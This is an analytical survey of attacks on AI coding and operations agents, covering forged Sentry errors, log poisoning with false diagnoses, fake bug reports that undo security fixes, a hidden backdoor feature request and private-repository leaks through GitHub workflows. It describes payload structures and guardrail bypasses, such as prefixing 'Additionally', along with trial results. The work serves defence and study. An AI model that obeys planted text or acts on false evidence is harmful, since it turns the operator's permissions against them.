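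The count of agents is better evidence because it records something that happened. Tenet reports more than 100 agents, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* and TechSpective (2026) both report agents at more than 100 organisations, including a technology company worth about $250 billion. According to Hackread, the package ran on Windows, macOS and in automated cloud pipelines during a validation period that ended on 17 June. Tenet's post is dated eight days earlier, so the tests may have continued after publication.

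It is much harder to establish what the 85% refers to, because the sources differ. The Hacker News describes it as the success rate of a controlled test against more than 100 organisations. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, also ties it to more than 100 real targets. The blog post *Agentjacking* describes it as a share of attempts on more than 100 running copies of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, an article that appears to be machine-written, applies it to Claude Code alone.

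These versions can't all be right. If agents at more than 100 organisations ran the package, and these were 85% of the organisations tested, Tenet must have tested at least 119. If it tested only slightly more than 100, agents at about 85 or 90 of them ran it. None of the reports gives the number of attempts or a separate result for each agent.

Failures are also hard to count. A tester who plants an error in a stranger's feed gets a signal only if the package runs. No signal could mean that the agent refused, that it asked the developer first, or that no agent read the error. To calculate a success rate, Tenet must have known when an agent read the forged error and did not act, which requires either its own test machines or the organisations' cooperation.

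Propelex (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that the organisations had consented and that in the failed attempts the agent asked for confirmation before running the command. Muncaster, The Hacker News and Hackread mention neither point. If Propelex is right, the 85% largely measures how many agents could run a new package without asking, and changing the agents' settings could lower it considerably.

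Tenet's important result is that the attack works against widely used agents in realistic conditions. The chance that a forged error sent to a random Sentry customer will succeed also depends on whether the customer uses an agent with Sentry, whether anyone asks it to look at the errors, and whether it picks the forged one, so the 85% does not measure that chance. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* found it unclear whether anyone had used the technique outside tests.

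Similar caution applies to Tenet's August 2026 follow-up, "Ghostjacking", in which a company's own agents reroute its e-mail and web traffic around its firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but this again does not mean that anyone has actually misled those companies' agents.

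### Who should fix it

Tenet reported the attack to Sentry on 3 June 2026. By Tenet's account, Sentry acknowledged it the same day but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Sentry did add a filter that blocks one string from Tenet's tests, but an attacker could get past it by changing the wording. As of 15 June, according to *Agentjacking*, Sentry had issued no statement of its own, so its position was known only through Tenet.

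Other reports give more of Sentry's reasoning, also second-hand. According to Hyrax (2026), Sentry pointed to the companies that make the models. CPO Magazine reports that Sentry named middleware, software that sits between the tracker and the agent, as the only defence. Sentry's published material supports part of this position. The company warns that strangers can send events, and VPNCentral notes that the repository for its MCP server says the server is designed for coding agents with a human in the loop. On this view, Sentry's product works as promised, and the fault lies with an agent that treats a stranger's error message as an instruction.

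Tenet is less consistent about what is at fault. In its post, it describes an architectural flaw in the combination of Sentry's open intake and Sentry's MCP server, which Tenet says returns the data to agents "as trusted system output". But in the same post, Tenet calls the weakness "a limitation of the models themselves". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that analysed the attack, is closer to the second view. It considers Sentry one example of a category that also includes issue trackers, support queues and log services.

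Making model makers responsible doesn't solve the problem, because they have no complete fix. OpenAI acknowledged in late 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully solved". The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes the result as a standoff in which nobody wants to take responsibility for the fix.

Sentry is right that it cannot reliably tell a forged crash from a real one, because an attacker can use the same key and send the same data as a browser reporting a genuine error. Replacing the key would not help a website for long, since the new key must also appear in the page source. But the attack also relied on an outsider's text passing for Sentry's advice in a document that Sentry's own MCP server produces. Sentry could escape the Markdown in each field, or enclose the fields in a way that their contents can't imitate. The agent would still read the planted command and might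 still run it, but the command would no longer appear to be Sentry's advice.

The rest is up to the people who build and configure the agents. They decide whether a command in an error report can run without a person's approval. Tenet seems to agree. After reporting that prompts had failed, it released free configurations for Cursor and Claude Code that, according to Callahan, require approval before the agent runs commands from outside tools. But the forged command looks like a normal repair step, and a developer who approves dozens of those a day may well approve it too.

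### Hard cases

Agentjacking is close to false evidence, since the forged resolution is a false statement about a remedy and the developer did ask for a remedy. It still counts as prompt injection because the attacker chose the exact action and the agent carried it out as written. If the attacker had written only that the fault disappears in a newer version of some library, the agent would have had to decide whether and how to upgrade. There are many intermediate forms, such as "Users report that reinstalling the package helps", which is grammatically a statement but leaves the agent about as much choice as an order does.

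A bug report may quote an attack. Suppose a researcher warns the web shop that its agent obeys planted text and includes the text as proof. An injection takes place only if the agent obeys the quoted text, regardless of its wording or the researcher's intention. If the agent labels the issue as a security matter instead, no injection has taken place. News coverage can quote attacks too. Hackread and *Agentjacking* both print Tenet's test command in full, so an agent asked to read about the attack will find it there. A filter that looks for the command would also block honest warnings.

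Honest reporters also normally make useful requests to run commands, such as "Please run the tests with detailed logging; you will see the crash." Whether an agent that complies has suffered an injection depends on what its operator told it to do. An agent told to reproduce bugs by following reporters' steps is doing its job. But if the operator told it only to choose labels, running the tests is an injection, even though the reporter was honest and the tests did no harm.

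In the first of these arrangements, a hostile reporter can supply steps that install a malicious package, and the agent will follow them with its operator's permission. This could do the same damage as a prompt injection, but it seems more accurate to call it a reckless grant of authority. The operator has agreed to run strangers' code, much like a project that runs a fork's tests with access to the project's secrets. Agentjacking differs because the developer had, at most, agreed to follow guidance from Sentry, and the guidance came from someone else.

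Forwarded messages make it harder to say who the outsider is. For example, a customer might write to a shop's support address, and an employee might copy the message into an internal ticket. The ticket then has the employee's name on it even though the customer wrote the message. If the agent obeys an instruction in the customer's message, this is prompt injection, because the employee passed the message on as information, not as a request. It would be different if the employee had written "please do what this customer asks".

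In the last case, the maintainers write the instruction and a contributor's agent reads it, which reverses the usual roles. Maintainers tired of machine-written submissions add a line to the project's issue template that tells AI agents to identify themselves, for example by putting a certain word in the title. If the contributor told the agent to follow the project's rules, the agent is authorised to comply and nothing has gone wrong. But if the contributor wanted to pass the work off as their own, and the maintainers put the line in an HTML comment where only an agent would find it, the agent obeys outsiders (the maintainers) against its user's wishes, through text the user never saw. This meets the definition of a prompt injection, though most maintainers would consider it fair.

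## False evidence that contains no instruction

An agent that refuses every instruction from a stranger can still do what the stranger wants if it believes false evidence. Such evidence misstates a cause or a remedy but gives no orders. The agent keeps working on its operator's task and chooses the harmful action itself, because that action would be sensible if the evidence were true.

Suppose a stranger sends ten copies of an invented error to the web shop's error feed, claiming that checkout is failing for every customer because the shop's signature check rejects valid payments. This check confirms that a payment notice really came from the payment company. The stranger never suggests turning it off, but the agent does so because its job is to get checkout working. Anyone can now send the shop a forged payment notice and receive goods for free.

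One way to recognise false evidence is to ask whether the operator would have wanted the action if the report had been true. The shop's developers might well have wanted a faulty check disabled for a night. But they would never want the agent to print its deployment token in a public comment, whatever was wrong with the shop, so a hidden comment asking for that can work only if the agent obeys it as an order.

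A model trained to rank instructions by source has a reason to reject an order that appears in a log. This training gives it no reason to reject a forged log line that only describes a fault, because the operator wants the agent to use such reports. The agent can reject the forged line only by finding out that it is false, so it needs another way to check the report.

False evidence can consist of data alone, without any sentences. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that chooses software libraries by their recorded success rates. An attacker submits false failure reports for a sound encryption library and false success reports for a malicious one, and the agent starts recommending the malicious library. Every record is correctly formatted and contains no prose, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording would find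 nothing.

### Writing into a stranger's logs

The most thorough test of false evidence is the telemetry study by Pasquini and colleagues, released in August 2025 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their attacker is an outsider who can use only the target's public website and doesn't know which model the agent runs on, which inputs the system logs, or whether a person approves the agent's actions.

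The researchers automated the attack in a tool called AIOpsDoom. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, means using AI to manage running systems. The attacker first scans the target to learn what software it runs. A crawler then clicks through the website and records the requests its pages send. Next, a fuzzer, a program that sends deliberately malformed input, repeats those requests with the attacker's text in place of the normal values. It changes headers, cookies and form fields one at a time, and also requests pages that do not exist.

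The attacker wants these requests to fail, because error records often include text the visitor sent. In a demonstration on a social-networking application, 120 requests left 29 records that contained the attacker's text. One came from an attempt to follow a nonexistent user whose name was the attacker's text. The number of such records depended heavily on what each application logged. Over the whole experiment, 100 requests produced on average about 75 on the social network, 22 on a hotel-booking site and between five and six on an online shop.

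The fuzzer also shuffles its requests, because agents often read only the latest records and the attacker can't tell which requests will leave a trace. A random order improves the odds that one of those traces is among the records the agent reads.

In the experiment, the same failures also set off the alert, which fired when an application returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds. The errors were real and only the explanation for them was false, so an agent that checked whether the site was returning errors would find that it was.

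The planted text has two parts, which Pasquini and colleagues call the lead and the body. The lead gives a plausible cause for the errors the attacker has just produced. The body gives a remedy that fits the cause and leaves the system open to attack. In their worked example, the lead attributes the missing pages to a web server that does not support the site's current encryption, and the body recommends upgrading the server from a particular package source, which would let the attacker install any code. The explanation is technically unsound, because over an encrypted connection a server can report a missing page only after the encryption has worked. But the text sounds like something an engineer might write, and it gives the agent a quick way to finish its task.

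The researchers call this technique "adversarial reward-hacking". Reward hacking usually means that an AI system finds a shortcut that satisfies its objective without doing what its designers wanted, but here the attacker plants the shortcut.

### The 180 trials

Pasquini and colleagues attacked the three applications already mentioned, each made up of many small services, as commercial systems often are. They tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, each on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash adds supervision of the workflow and can learn from past failures. The attacker tried to get the agent to apply one of three harmful remedies: adding a malicious package source, downgrading a service to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a setting, such as by moving health checks from encrypted to unencrypted connections.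 The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times on freshly installed machines.

A trial counted as a success if the agent's final remedy matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand. The figures therefore count harmful remedies that agents chose, which cause damage only if a person or another agent carries them out.

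The attack succeeded in about 90% of trials. Koetzle and Pasquini's *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?* reports an average of 89.2%, but its breakdown of failures lists 20 failed runs, which would make the rate 88.9%. The agent's design hardly affected the success rate. The model mattered more, with a success rate of 96% against GPT-4o and 84% against GPT-4.1. Even the most resistant set-up, Flash running on GPT-4.1, proposed the attacker's remedy in 82% of its runs.

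Downgrades worked best, at 93%, probably because rolling back to an older version is a common repair. The attack also worked without an alert. When the strongest set-up inspected the applications on a schedule, it adopted the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 runs.

These rates are out of date. The study used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. The rate fell from 96% for GPT-4o to 84% for GPT-4.1, which suggests that better models resist more often.

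The design also favoured the attacker in one respect, because the applications had no faults of their own that an agent could have found instead of accepting the planted explanation. The correct diagnosis was that somebody was bombarding the site with bad requests. In a real outage, the logs would usually also contain evidence of the true cause, and the trials cannot show how often an agent would then prefer the planted explanation.

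### Ten injections that failed

To test how much the wording mattered, Pasquini and colleagues used the set-up that was easiest to attack, the social network with a ReAct agent on GPT-4o. They sent text into the logs by the same route and kept the malicious remedy, but replaced the false cause before it with one of ten standard injection phrases, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. They tried each phrase three times, with the model provider's optional safety filters switched off.

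None of the attempts succeeded. In just over half of them, the agent identified the text as coming from a bot or an attacker and proposed countermeasures. In most of the others, it ignored the text and investigated the errors.

The payload is strictly a hybrid of false evidence and injection, because the body of the planted text is worded as an order (in effect, "upgrade the server") and the attacker chose the exact action, as with the forged Sentry error. But the comparison suggests that the false evidence persuaded the agents, since the same order was highly effective after a false cause and had no effect after a standard injection phrase. The agents also presented the remedy as the conclusion of their own investigation and gave reasons for it, rather than reporting that they had carried out a command.

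The contrast may overstate the effect of the explanation, because all ten injection phrases are well known and several would make any recent model more likely to refuse. The researchers did not try the remedy alone, without a false cause or an injection phrase before it. They also did not try a false cause with no remedy, which would be the purest test of false evidence.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found a similar pattern in security logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, they added text to records of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini, another old model, to assess them. Explicit orders to ignore previous instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless. A forged end-of-log marker, followed by a false statement that the final classification was benign, worked in 17% of cases. When the model was asked to summarise the record instead, the same forgery worked in 96%. The model seldom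 explicitly called the attack benign. Instead, it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Attackers can therefore also use false evidence to prevent action, which leaves no suspicious command for anyone to notice.

### Why some trials failed

Thirteen of the 20 failed runs in the telemetry study involved the hotel-booking site. There, an outsider could influence only the traces that contained the web addresses of requests. Software replaces spaces and many other characters in web addresses with codes, which garbled the attacker's sentences so badly that agents often ignored them. The attack still worked in 82% of the hotel trials.

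Five failures occurred in the online shop. It produced a lot of telemetry that an outsider could not influence, so an agent was less likely to see a planted record before settling on a diagnosis. An attacker could probably compensate by sending more requests.

In other failed runs, the agent recognised the attack. The planted records can look odd. A log entry for an unknown user, for example, had two clauses of repair advice in place of the name. GPT-4.1 noticed such things more often than GPT-4o did, and recognition is the only one of these causes of failure that should become more common as models improve. The garbling and the dilution were side effects of how two applications kept their records, not deliberate protections.

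### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often added supporting detail to the attacker's false story. In the worked example, the attacker's text mentioned only the web server's name and a problem with encryption. The agent looked up the server's exact version inside the system, down to the release candidate. Its final report gave that version, called it outdated and wrongly said this was why requests were failing.

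Pasquini and colleagues observed this repeatedly and found it worrying because it makes the diagnosis more convincing to whoever must approve the fix. An engineer in a hurry is likely to check the details that are easiest to verify, and those are all true. The version number is correct, the server does run that software, and the errors did occur, but the claimed link between them is false. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) raises a related concern that analysts may trust fabricated findings reported by an agent investigating a break-in because the agent's other findings are well supported.

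How much this matters in practice is unknown. The telemetry study did not show the diagnoses to engineers, so it did not measure how many would have approved them, or how many more would have approved an embellished version than a bare one. The mechanism is still plausible enough to weaken the case for approval as a safeguard, because a false diagnosis, unlike a hidden instruction, can be in full view and confidently written by the agent.

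### Tests on newer models

*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as debugging agents on Amazon's cloud. Shah wrote 32 attack texts and placed them in realistic logs, error reports and build output. A few were undisguised instructions, but many posed as routine fixes and cited an invented procedure or incident guide. The agents could run any command, and the test software intercepted dangerous ones before they took effect. Shah tested each model five times on each text, and also on ten harmless records, some of which described repairs already completed.

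| Model | Ran the planted command as written | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
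| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The disguise mattered here too, as GPT-4o resisted one openly marked override in all five attempts but ran a command disguised as a documented fix in all five. Devstral 2 also ran the disguised command every time, with the justification "The resolution is documented in the logs".

A model that runs a planted command may simply be obeying it, so the effect of false evidence is clearer in runs where the model read the planted text and then took a different dangerous step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, and it pointed out the attack in 72% of runs. Yet in 19% it ran a different dangerous command, which it never did in 50 runs on harmless records. The planted text probably influenced its diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such effect, since it ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records. These comparisons are rough, because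 Shah identified dangerous commands by pattern matching and considers that method brittle. Some of the commands counted as different will also have been variants of the planted one.

Llama 3.3 ran dangerous commands in 44% of the runs on harmless records, with no attacker involved. An agent that treats any repair described in a log as one to carry out now can do damage even when the log is accurate.

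*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models on 196 false notices about matters such as payments, passwords and changed schedules. A user asked the model to act on each notice, so the request had proper authority and only the notice was false. The model first rated the notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a later model, then took the harmful action in 29% of all cases, and in 27% of those where it had just rated the notice untrustworthy. Without the rating step, the overall figure rose to 48%. The other four models, which were older and smaller, acted on between 63% and 99% of the notices they distrusted.

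So a model may suspect that a report is false and still act on it. Getting better at spotting false reports may therefore not be enough to make agents safe, although Gemini's much lower rates suggest that better models also act on fewer of them. None of these experiments repeats the telemetry attack itself on a model from late 2026.

### False bug reports

Coding agents that repair bugs can be deceived in the same way. They change code to remove the faults described in bug reports, so a report that describes a protection as a fault leads them to remove the protection.

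Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, tested this on copies of five well-known Python projects, including the web framework Django. They used SWE-agent, which at the time led the main benchmark for automated bug repair, running on Claude Sonnet 4. They had a small open model that runs on a home computer write the false reports, and told it to write like a developer in a hurry, slightly annoyed and not too tidy. For many of the reports, they first gave it the relevant code and its change history.

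In 14 of the 51 reports, the goal was to undo an earlier security fix. One concerned a Django function that strips formatting tags from web text. The developers had added a check that stops the function on certain malformed input, which could otherwise tie up the server. The false report claimed that this check was rejecting legitimate pages with long tags and asked for a return to the old behaviour. Although the report mentioned that the check was a security fix, SWE-agent removed it.

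The agent produced a patch for all 51 reports, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted. The reports used several kinds of attack, not all of which involved false evidence. Ten asked for tests that would send secrets to an outside server, which any security-minded reader should notice. Five made the agent do unrelated work, such as adding a file with the digits of pi written out in English. The 14 attempts to reverse security fixes are the clearest cases of an agent being misled about a fault, and 13 of them succeeded.

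Twelve of the 51 patches made the project's own tests fail, including seven of the 14 that targeted a security fix. But 35 patches caused no new failures. A test suite checks only the behaviour its developers thought to test, so if a project fixed a security hole without adding a test for it, the suite won't detect the hole's return.

An experienced developer and a security specialist read all the reports and found them plausible at first glance. They thought a closer look would expose most of them, but found the reversals and the reports designed only to waste time harder to spot. Both knew what they were reading, and a maintainer with fifty open issues would probably do worse.

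The attacker also spends far less than the defender. Each false report cost about 0.03 cents to generate, while each repair attempt cost the defender 87 cents on average. An attacker can therefore afford to send many reports to many projects and wait for one patch to get through.

Like the telemetry experiment, the study tested only one agent, using a model from 2025. But it did give the agent a normal job, without formatting tricks or hidden content. A report that a security check breaks legitimate pages may even be true, since security fixes do break things and maintainers sometimes withdraw them. The agent would have to weigh the inconvenience against the danger, and the report mentions only the inconvenience.

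### A feature request with a backdoor

A case from September 2026 shows the risk of having an agent carry out strangers' requests. Kings_Herald is a small game bot for the chat service Discord. Users can ask for new features, the bot files each request as a GitHub issue, and the owner has a coding agent build the features. Nakibly and Babo found that issue 21 asked for a new command and, in hidden text, for the game to award the requester a million points whenever anyone used it. The agent was to keep this secret during review and could encode the requester's name in the code to disguise it.

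Only points in a game were at stake, but the text is structured like a backdoor. It combines a useful feature, a secret benefit for one person, and advice on how to get the feature past the reviewer. Nakibly and Babo describe the text as plain English that needs no exploit, "only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification".

The issue makes a request and does not misstate a fault, so it is not false evidence in the strict sense. It is also an unusual prompt injection, because the owner had set the agent up to do what users asked, and the agent could not treat every outside instruction as illegitimate. It had to recognise that this request went against the owner's interests, which the demand for secrecy showed. A more careful attacker would have left out that demand and described the million points as a reward for testing the command, which would have been a false statement about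 the feature's purpose.

Nakibly and Babo recorded what people posted, but not whether the agent complied. They later replayed the issue, along with 42 other attacks, on five models from 2026, and none of the five carried out the Kings_Herald request. This result is weaker than it seems because each model gave only one response and had a shell but no dedicated file-editing tool. A coding agent normally begins by reading the existing code, so a model that would have gone on to build the backdoor might have shown no sign of it in that response.

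### Would an agent that ignores instructions be safe?

Someone who sees prompt injection as the whole problem might expect better training to solve it, because an agent that ignored every outside instruction would be safe. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. A stranger can influence the agent only through the reports that it reads.
2. A report can lead the agent to a harmful action only if the agent obeys an instruction in it.
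3. The agent never obeys an instruction in a report.

If all three hold, no stranger can lead the agent to a harmful action.

Premise 1 is roughly right for the attacks considered here, if "reports" covers measurements as well as text. Premise 3 is beyond current training methods, which only make obedience less likely, and the Kings_Herald agent could not satisfy it and still do its job. Even if some agent did satisfy it, the argument would fail because premise 2 is false. An agent's actions depend on what it believes as well as on its goal, so a stranger can change what it does by giving it false information, without changing the goal. In the telemetry study, the agents resisted all the standard injections but accepted most of the false diagnoses.

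A defender of the argument could define "instruction" as anything in a report that affects what the agent does. Premise 2 would then be true by definition, but premise 3 would require an agent that no report can influence, which would be useless. Even partly reducing the influence of reports makes an agent less useful. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about false notices, its rate of harmful actions fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it completed fell from 89% to 48%.

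A more promising reply is that the agent should take facts from reports but never remedies. This would help, because it is hard to make an agent invent the address of a malicious package source. The attacker would have to find a false cause for which the agent's own usual remedy is harmful, and many usual remedies, such as restarting a server, do little damage. But attackers could still trigger some harmful ones. The web shop's stranger got the signature check turned off without proposing any remedy. No published trial measures how far the success rate would fall if attackers could only misstate causes. Pasquini and colleagues propose a stricter defence, AIOpsShield, because the injection detectors they tried missed nearly all of the false diagnoses. It replaces outsiders' words with neutral labels before the agent reads them.

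An agent that ignored outside instructions would still be safer than today's agents, because it would not take actions that no fault could justify, such as publishing its own token. But false evidence could lead it to take harmful actions that are sometimes the right repair, such as downgrading a service, removing a library, or relaxing a check (the right repair if the check rejects valid input).

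## How a report gains the agent's permissions

A stranger who files an issue with the web shop cannot release software or change a server's settings, but the shop's agent can do both. Planted instructions and false evidence cause damage by getting the agent to use its access for the stranger's benefit. Security researchers call this failure the "confused deputy" problem, a term they were using decades before language models could call tools.

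### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

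The same directory held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy considers and rejects several checks the compiler could have made. It could have refused every file in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could have refused the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became dangerous only when the compiler later received its licence to write in the system directory.

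Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who started it and its own licence. The compiler used its licence to write to a file that the customer had chosen, because it could not specify to the operating system which authority to apply. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to a particular file that also carries permission to use it. With capabilities, the customer would give the compiler a reference to the output file, and could give it one to the billing file only if the customer already had access to that file.

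### An agent with two sources of authority

The web shop's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the developers' deployment token, and it acts partly on text that strangers write. If a planted instruction leads it to release a malicious version, the deployment service accepts the release because the token is valid. The service has no way to detect that the instruction came from an issue.

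Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler's code always kept the customer's file name separate from its own, so its programmers could have attached the right permission to each write if the operating system had let them. A language model doesn't separate the developers' instructions from a stranger's issue in this way. Even if the agent held one capability for commenting on issues and another for releasing software, the stranger's text could still influence which one it used. The software that starts the agent would have to enforce the separation, for instance by withholding the release capability from any run that a stranger's issue started.

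Separating the two authorities does not help against false evidence. When the shop's agent turns off the signature check because of an invented error, it uses the developers' authority for what it takes to be the developers' purpose. A rule that made it declare whose authority it was using would not stop it, because it would truthfully name the developers. The agent is still a confused deputy, because a stranger who could not change the setting has got the agent to change it. Only a limit on what the agent may do for the developers themselves would prevent the change.

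### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that data can be stolen through an agent that has three things at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The agent can send out stolen data by putting it in the web address of an image that a tool loads or a link that the user clicks.

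Willison's example of a single tool with all three is GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent read issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed how an outsider could exploit it. According to Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, they filed an issue in a public repository complaining that the project's author deserved more recognition. They asked the reader to fix this by reading the README files (introductory pages) of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter of documentation. An agent that followed these instructions could put private information in a pull request that anyone could read.

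The developer only had to ask an assistant connected to GitHub, such as Claude Desktop, to look through the open issues. BeyondMachines credits the discovery to the security company Invariant Labs, whose scanners search for what it calls "toxic agent flows". GitHub's access controls worked correctly, because the developer's token had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one.

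### GitLost

A year later, Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, obtained a similar leak from an agent that ran without a user's request. *GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes the attack, which targeted GitHub Agentic Workflows. In these workflows, maintainers write instructions in ordinary language, and an agent carries them out when something happens in the repository.

Assigning an issue started the workflow. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, one item in it asked what was in a private repository's README. An automated rule assigned the issue, and the agent posted the README files of a public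 and a private repository in its comment.

GitHub had guardrails against this. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the agent refused the instruction when it stood alone but complied when the researchers put the word "Additionally" in front, apparently because the model then treated the request as part of its existing task. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) concludes that the model's own behaviour enforces part of the security boundary. The added word would not have affected an ordinary access rule.

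An outsider would still need the name of a private repository, but an agent may supply that too. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow built on the coding agent Cline, which anyone could start by mentioning it in a comment. An issue disguised as a routine diagnostic request got the agent to list its owner's private repositories. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model. The same request failed against workflows that used Claude and Gemini.

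Noma tested only its own repositories, so GitLost does not show how many organisations have such a workflow. Expert Insights attributes the leak to both excessive permissions and the weak guardrail. According to The Next Web, Noma believes no code can fix the flaw and proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the warning when The Next Web reported this, and it did not answer questions from The Register. Even without a code fix, the agent would have had nothing private to publish if the customer had given it a token that could read only the public repository.

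The product's read-only default is not enough protection, because the agent did its damage by reading. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the preview ended on 28 October. The released version keeps that default and still handles writing separately, but InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that these protections do not cover workflows whose authors grant write permission directly or add their own jobs.

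### Harm without all three parts

Stealing data seems to require all three parts of the trifecta, provided that "private data" includes passwords and tokens and "a way out" includes anything a stranger can observe. Even a label might count as a way out. If an agent that labels issues could read private code, a stranger could ask it a yes-or-no question about that code and read the answer from the label.

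Other kinds of harm have fewer requirements. Meta widened the test in October 2025 with its "Agents Rule of Two", which says that an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Including state changes covers sabotage, which Willison's version leaves out. But the rule still permits an agent to process untrustworthy inputs and change state if it has no access to sensitive systems or private data. Two days later, Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that this combination can do harm by itself.

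His objection seems right. An agent that labels reports for a wholly public project can hide a security report under the wrong label without knowing any secrets. The rule could cover this case by counting any system an agent can damage as sensitive, but almost every agent with write access would then have the second property too, and the rule would forbid them all to read strangers' text.

A stranger with only a GitHub account can run up costs for a repository's owner just by getting an agent to read a pull request. The attack needs no private data and no way to send data out. Isbarov and colleagues opened a pull request whose description filled GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and got the agent to give the longest possible answer. The workflow resubmitted the whole conversation to the model at each step, which cost the owner $1.11 with Claude Opus 4.7. A run in which the agent refused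 still cost $0.32. These sums are small, but an attacker can open many pull requests.

Keeping private data away from an agent deals with data theft, but the operator still has to consider what the agent can change and how much it costs to run.

### From the prompt to a tool or a script

Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a stranger's text can gain a workflow's permissions. In what they call Prompt-to-Agent, the text steers an agent that has its own tools, and the agent runs a command or posts a comment. In Prompt-to-Script, the text influences a model's output, and an ordinary script then acts on that output.

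Anyone who opened an issue could start the Codex issue labeller, because its maintainers had set the list of allowed users to a wildcard. Codex is an agent, so an instruction in the issue could make it use any tools the job gave it.

The script route uses the second job, which applies the labels that Codex returns. The job's script contains no model and never receives the issue's text, so a reviewer who looked only at that job would not notice that a stranger could influence it. OpenAI acknowledged the report.

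Mislabelling one's own issue does little harm, but Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem in an example workflow that Google published with its Gemini component. The workflow gave Gemini a batch of issues and asked for a list of issue numbers with labels for each. The script checked that the labels were valid, but not that the numbers came from the batch. A stranger could write an issue that made Gemini return the number of somebody else's issue or pull request, and the script would relabel it.

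This is almost exactly the flaw in Hardy's compiler, because a stranger names the target and a program with wider permissions writes to it. The repair, based on the idea of capabilities, would be to take the issue numbers from the workflow's own records, so that the model can choose only the labels. More than 100 other workflows had adopted Google's example or something close to it. Google corrected the example after Wang and colleagues reported the flaw.

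GitHub's official template for summarising new issues had a different fault. It had a model write a one-paragraph summary, then inserted the output into a shell command between single quotation marks. This allowed script injection through the model, because a stranger's issue could get it to output a closing quotation mark followed by a command. The usual fix for script injection works here, and GitHub applied it in late February 2026 by moving the summary into an environment variable. Wang and colleagues still found 93 workflows using the old version. No quoting rule would have fixed Google's example, because every character of the output was legitimate.

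### A survey of 13,392 workflows

Only 21 of the 1,033 components that Wang and colleagues studied have caller checks. The researchers classed 160 of the 1,033 as agents and 572 as simpler components that call a language model. The other 301 turned out not to use a language model.

They then ran their taint-tracking tool on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories, and it flagged 519. After manual review, they judged 496 of these exploitable (3.7% of all the workflows). Others had already reported 153 of the 496 without getting them fixed, and the remaining 343 were previously unknown.

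In 86.5% of the exploitable cases, the stranger's text came from the title or body of an issue. The script route appeared in 419 cases and the tool route in 103, with both present in 26. GitHub's AI Inference component accounts for 393 of the cases. It returns text and has no tools, so most of the vulnerable workflows did not contain an agent in the strict sense. The model wrote an answer, and a script with write permission acted on it. Removing a model's tools therefore gives only partial protection.

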